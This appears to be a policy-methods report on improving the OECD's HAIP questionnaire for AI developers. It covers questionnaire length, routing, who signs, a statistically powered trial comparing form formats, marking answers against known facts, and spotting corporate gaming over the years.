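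Length affects whether people respond. Beebe et al. (2010) cite evidence from 56 trials that the odds of replying to a postal survey were about 1.64 times as high for shorter questionnaires. If half the people sent a long questionnaire replied, about 62% of those sent a short one would. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, reports that several studies of web surveys found no effect on participation when people did not know the length beforehand, while others found that fewer people took part when told the survey would take longer. A company will read the form before agreeing to answer it, so a voluntary scheme can't hide the length.

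The evidence on whether longer questionnaires get worse answers is mixed. In the web survey in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality* (Galesic and Bosnjak, 2009), people left more questions blank near the end and wrote shorter answers to open ones, according to Revilla and Hoehne (2020). But *Surely Shorter is Better* compared 50-minute and 35-minute versions of a European survey in Austria and found only a slightly higher response rate for the shorter one, with no such difference in data quality.

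The questions on which a release depends should come first. Tiredness probably matters less to a company that can divide the questions between teams, but the employee who coordinates the answers may still have less patience for the last section. Factual questions should also come before requests for an overall judgement, because a company that has just called its testing "robust" may be reluctant to admit that nobody checked the internet connection.

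### Routing and last year's answers

Long forms use routing, where an answer determines which questions come next. Routing spares people irrelevant questions, but it can also reward a thin answer with fewer questions. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company could skip the entire whistleblowing section by choosing "Prefer not to answer" or stating that it had no policy. On HAIP 2.0, a company that ticks "Not applicable" for its work with outside groups doesn't have to give examples of that work.

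"Not applicable" is especially tempting because it avoids extra work and embarrassment, so each answer should lead to a follow-up of similar length. A company that answers "no" could explain what it does instead, and one that chooses "not applicable" could state the fact that makes the question irrelevant.

Companies have to complete the HAIP form at least once a year, and will want to reuse their answers. The form could fill in the company's name and size automatically, but for other questions it should show last year's answer beside an empty box. Survey researchers call a similar technique dependent interviewing. It reduces accidental differences between years, though people may just confirm the old answer. To discourage this, the form could ask for the date somebody last checked the fact. A company that had checked could answer in seconds by writing "Unchanged, checked on 3 March".

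### Who answers and who signs

Under the OECD's rules, organisations attest that their answers are accurate "to the best of their knowledge". An executive could truthfully attest to that without asking anyone. The person who ran the tests should sign the eight statements, and an executive with the power to delay a release should sign the whole form and list the people they consulted.

The form can't assume that every company has a suitable executive. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer in the 12 safety frameworks they graded, and the median score was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Engineers can't answer everything alone either. In Johnson and Heidari's classroom study, one student complained that the technical members of the team didn't know the legal terms on their form.

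Moving the signature to the top of the form is unlikely to help. A 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed before answering. The same researchers failed to reproduce the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after others found signs of fabricated data in one of its experiments. A signature probably matters more if the person signing could later be held responsible for a mistake.

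### Examples that are not worth copying

Because companies may copy a model answer, a real answer that failed is a safer example. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company's disclosures item by item and gives zero for its answer on how it acquires training data. The answer reads smoothly, but it mostly lists sources (publicly available information, material from partners, and information from users and trainers) when the question was about methods.

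The form could pair a failed answer with a good one from another industry. For example, a chemical plant might report the date of its last alarm test, the number of alarms that failed and the relevant page of the maintenance log. An AI company could see how much detail to give, but couldn't paste the example in as its own answer.

### A trial with eight developers

These changes are plausible, but they might make the forms longer without making the answers more truthful. A trial could test this, and the result would matter because the OECD already turns the answers into statistics. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 20 of the 26 organisations that build or deploy AI agents, or 77%, have specific practices for identifying the risks. If a change of format led two of the 26 to answer differently, that figure would move by nearly 8 percentage points.

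The obvious trial would give four developers the old form and four the new one. If each answered 40 questions, the assessor would have 320 answers, which sounds like plenty. But answers from the same company resemble one another, because some companies are candid throughout and others evasive throughout. Suppose the correlation between answers from the same developer is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the variation in quality comes from differences between companies. Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect":

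1 + (40 − 1) × 0.2 = 8.8

320 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 36

The 320 answers are worth about 36 independent ones, or 18 for each form. Adding questions barely helps, because even unlimited answers from eight developers would be worth only 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 independent ones. If half of the answers on the old form were good, the new form would have to raise that share by at least 46 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A smaller difference could easily arise because the more candid companies happened to get the new form.

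It would be much better for every developer to answer 20 questions in the old format and 20 in the new one, chosen at random. For each question, four developers would get the old format and four the new, so neither would end up with the easier questions. A company's general candour would then affect both sets of answers equally and cancel out of the comparison. Only the other four-fifths of the variation would remain:

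320 ÷ 0.8 = 400

For comparing formats, the same 320 answers would now be as informative as 400 independent ones, and the trial could detect an improvement as small as about 14 points. This assumes that the new format helps every company equally. If its effect varied by around 10 points from company to company, the smallest detectable improvement would be closer to 20 points. The correlation of 0.2 is also an assumption, but it could be estimated from the trial's results.

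The trial should compare the old question with the complete rewrite. Testing six formats to find out which change helped most would leave about 53 of the 320 answers for each, too few to detect most differences smaller than 24 points.

If a form mixes the old and new formats, a company that has just looked up evidence for one question may answer the next more carefully, even in the old format, which would make the rewrite look less useful than it is. The assessor could reduce this effect by sending the two sets of questions a few weeks apart, with half the companies getting the old format first. Recruiting eight developers would be harder, since several did not answer even the 2026 company survey.

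### Marking answers against known facts

Longer and more polished answers would impress a marker who had only the form, so the assessor needs some questions whose answers it already knows. Government testers can supply some of those answers. For example, OpenAI reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent. The assessor could ask how many serious vulnerabilities outsiders had found in the product and compare the answer with the testers' findings.

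Public facts make a weak test. OpenAI has acknowledged that a misconfigured outside test environment gave its models access to the internet, and the OECD's own incident monitor lists the Anthropic case, so neither company would be likely to deny these events on a form. Confidential test results and earlier private filings would be better, but the assessor may have few of them. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two companies might not let the UK's AI Security Institute test their new models.

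If the assessor knew the answers to only 10 of the 40 questions, the smallest improvement in accuracy that the trial could reliably detect would double, from 14 points to 28. The trial could still score answers to all 40 on whether they were complete, specific and checkable.

The markers should not know which company or format they are marking, but they could easily tell yes/no answers from a paragraph. One person could therefore rewrite each answer as a plain list of claims, without names. Two others, working separately, would mark each known fact as correctly reported, wrongly reported or missing. Wrong and missing need separate marks because a format that replaced omissions with false statements would not be an improvement.

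### Practice with an invented company

The assessor could try the form on an invented developer before sending it to eight real ones. The OECD refined HAIP 2.0 through a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Such a pilot is most useful if staff think aloud as they answer, but it can't show whether their answers are true unless someone already knows the facts.

The assessor could test both forms on an invented company, about which it would know every fact. It could write a file of test logs, emails and contracts, including an email in which a contractor mentions that its machines are online. Former AI company staff would get the file and one of the two forms at random. The assessor would count how many people found the problem with each form and how many reported it. To imitate a company's motives, it could pay a bonus to people whose answers made the company look safe.

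The file would have to be thorough. One of Johnson and Heidari's students, who had little information about the product, wrote that the team had "made a lot of assumptions" to complete the form. Johnson and Heidari also warn that a classroom exercise can't replace a study in a real organisation. No bonus can reproduce the fear of delaying a launch worth billions, so a form that failed this exercise would probably fail with real companies too, but passing would be weaker evidence that it would work with them.

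### Signs of gaming in later years

Companies will learn how the form works. If the assessor asks for evidence about internet access every year, they will document internet access well and neglect the rest, so at least one of the two requests for evidence should be chosen at random. A company might also delay a potentially embarrassing test until a week after the reporting period ends, so the assessor should sometimes ask for a list of tests run just before and after the period. If "partly" became the usual answer, with much the same explanation from every company, the assessor would learn as little from it as from "not applicable".

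A rise in flattering answers is harder to interpret, because companies may have improved. Suppose 60% of answers are "yes" in the first year and 85% in the third. If the evidence supports 70% of the "yes" answers that the assessor checks in each of those years, unsupported "yes" answers would have risen from 18% to about 26% of all answers. If the evidence supports 90% of those checked in the third year instead, they would have fallen to under 9%, and the companies would probably have improved their testing or at least their records.

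To make this comparison, the assessor needs to keep a few questions unchanged from year to year, even after thinking of better wording, because new wording could also change the answers.
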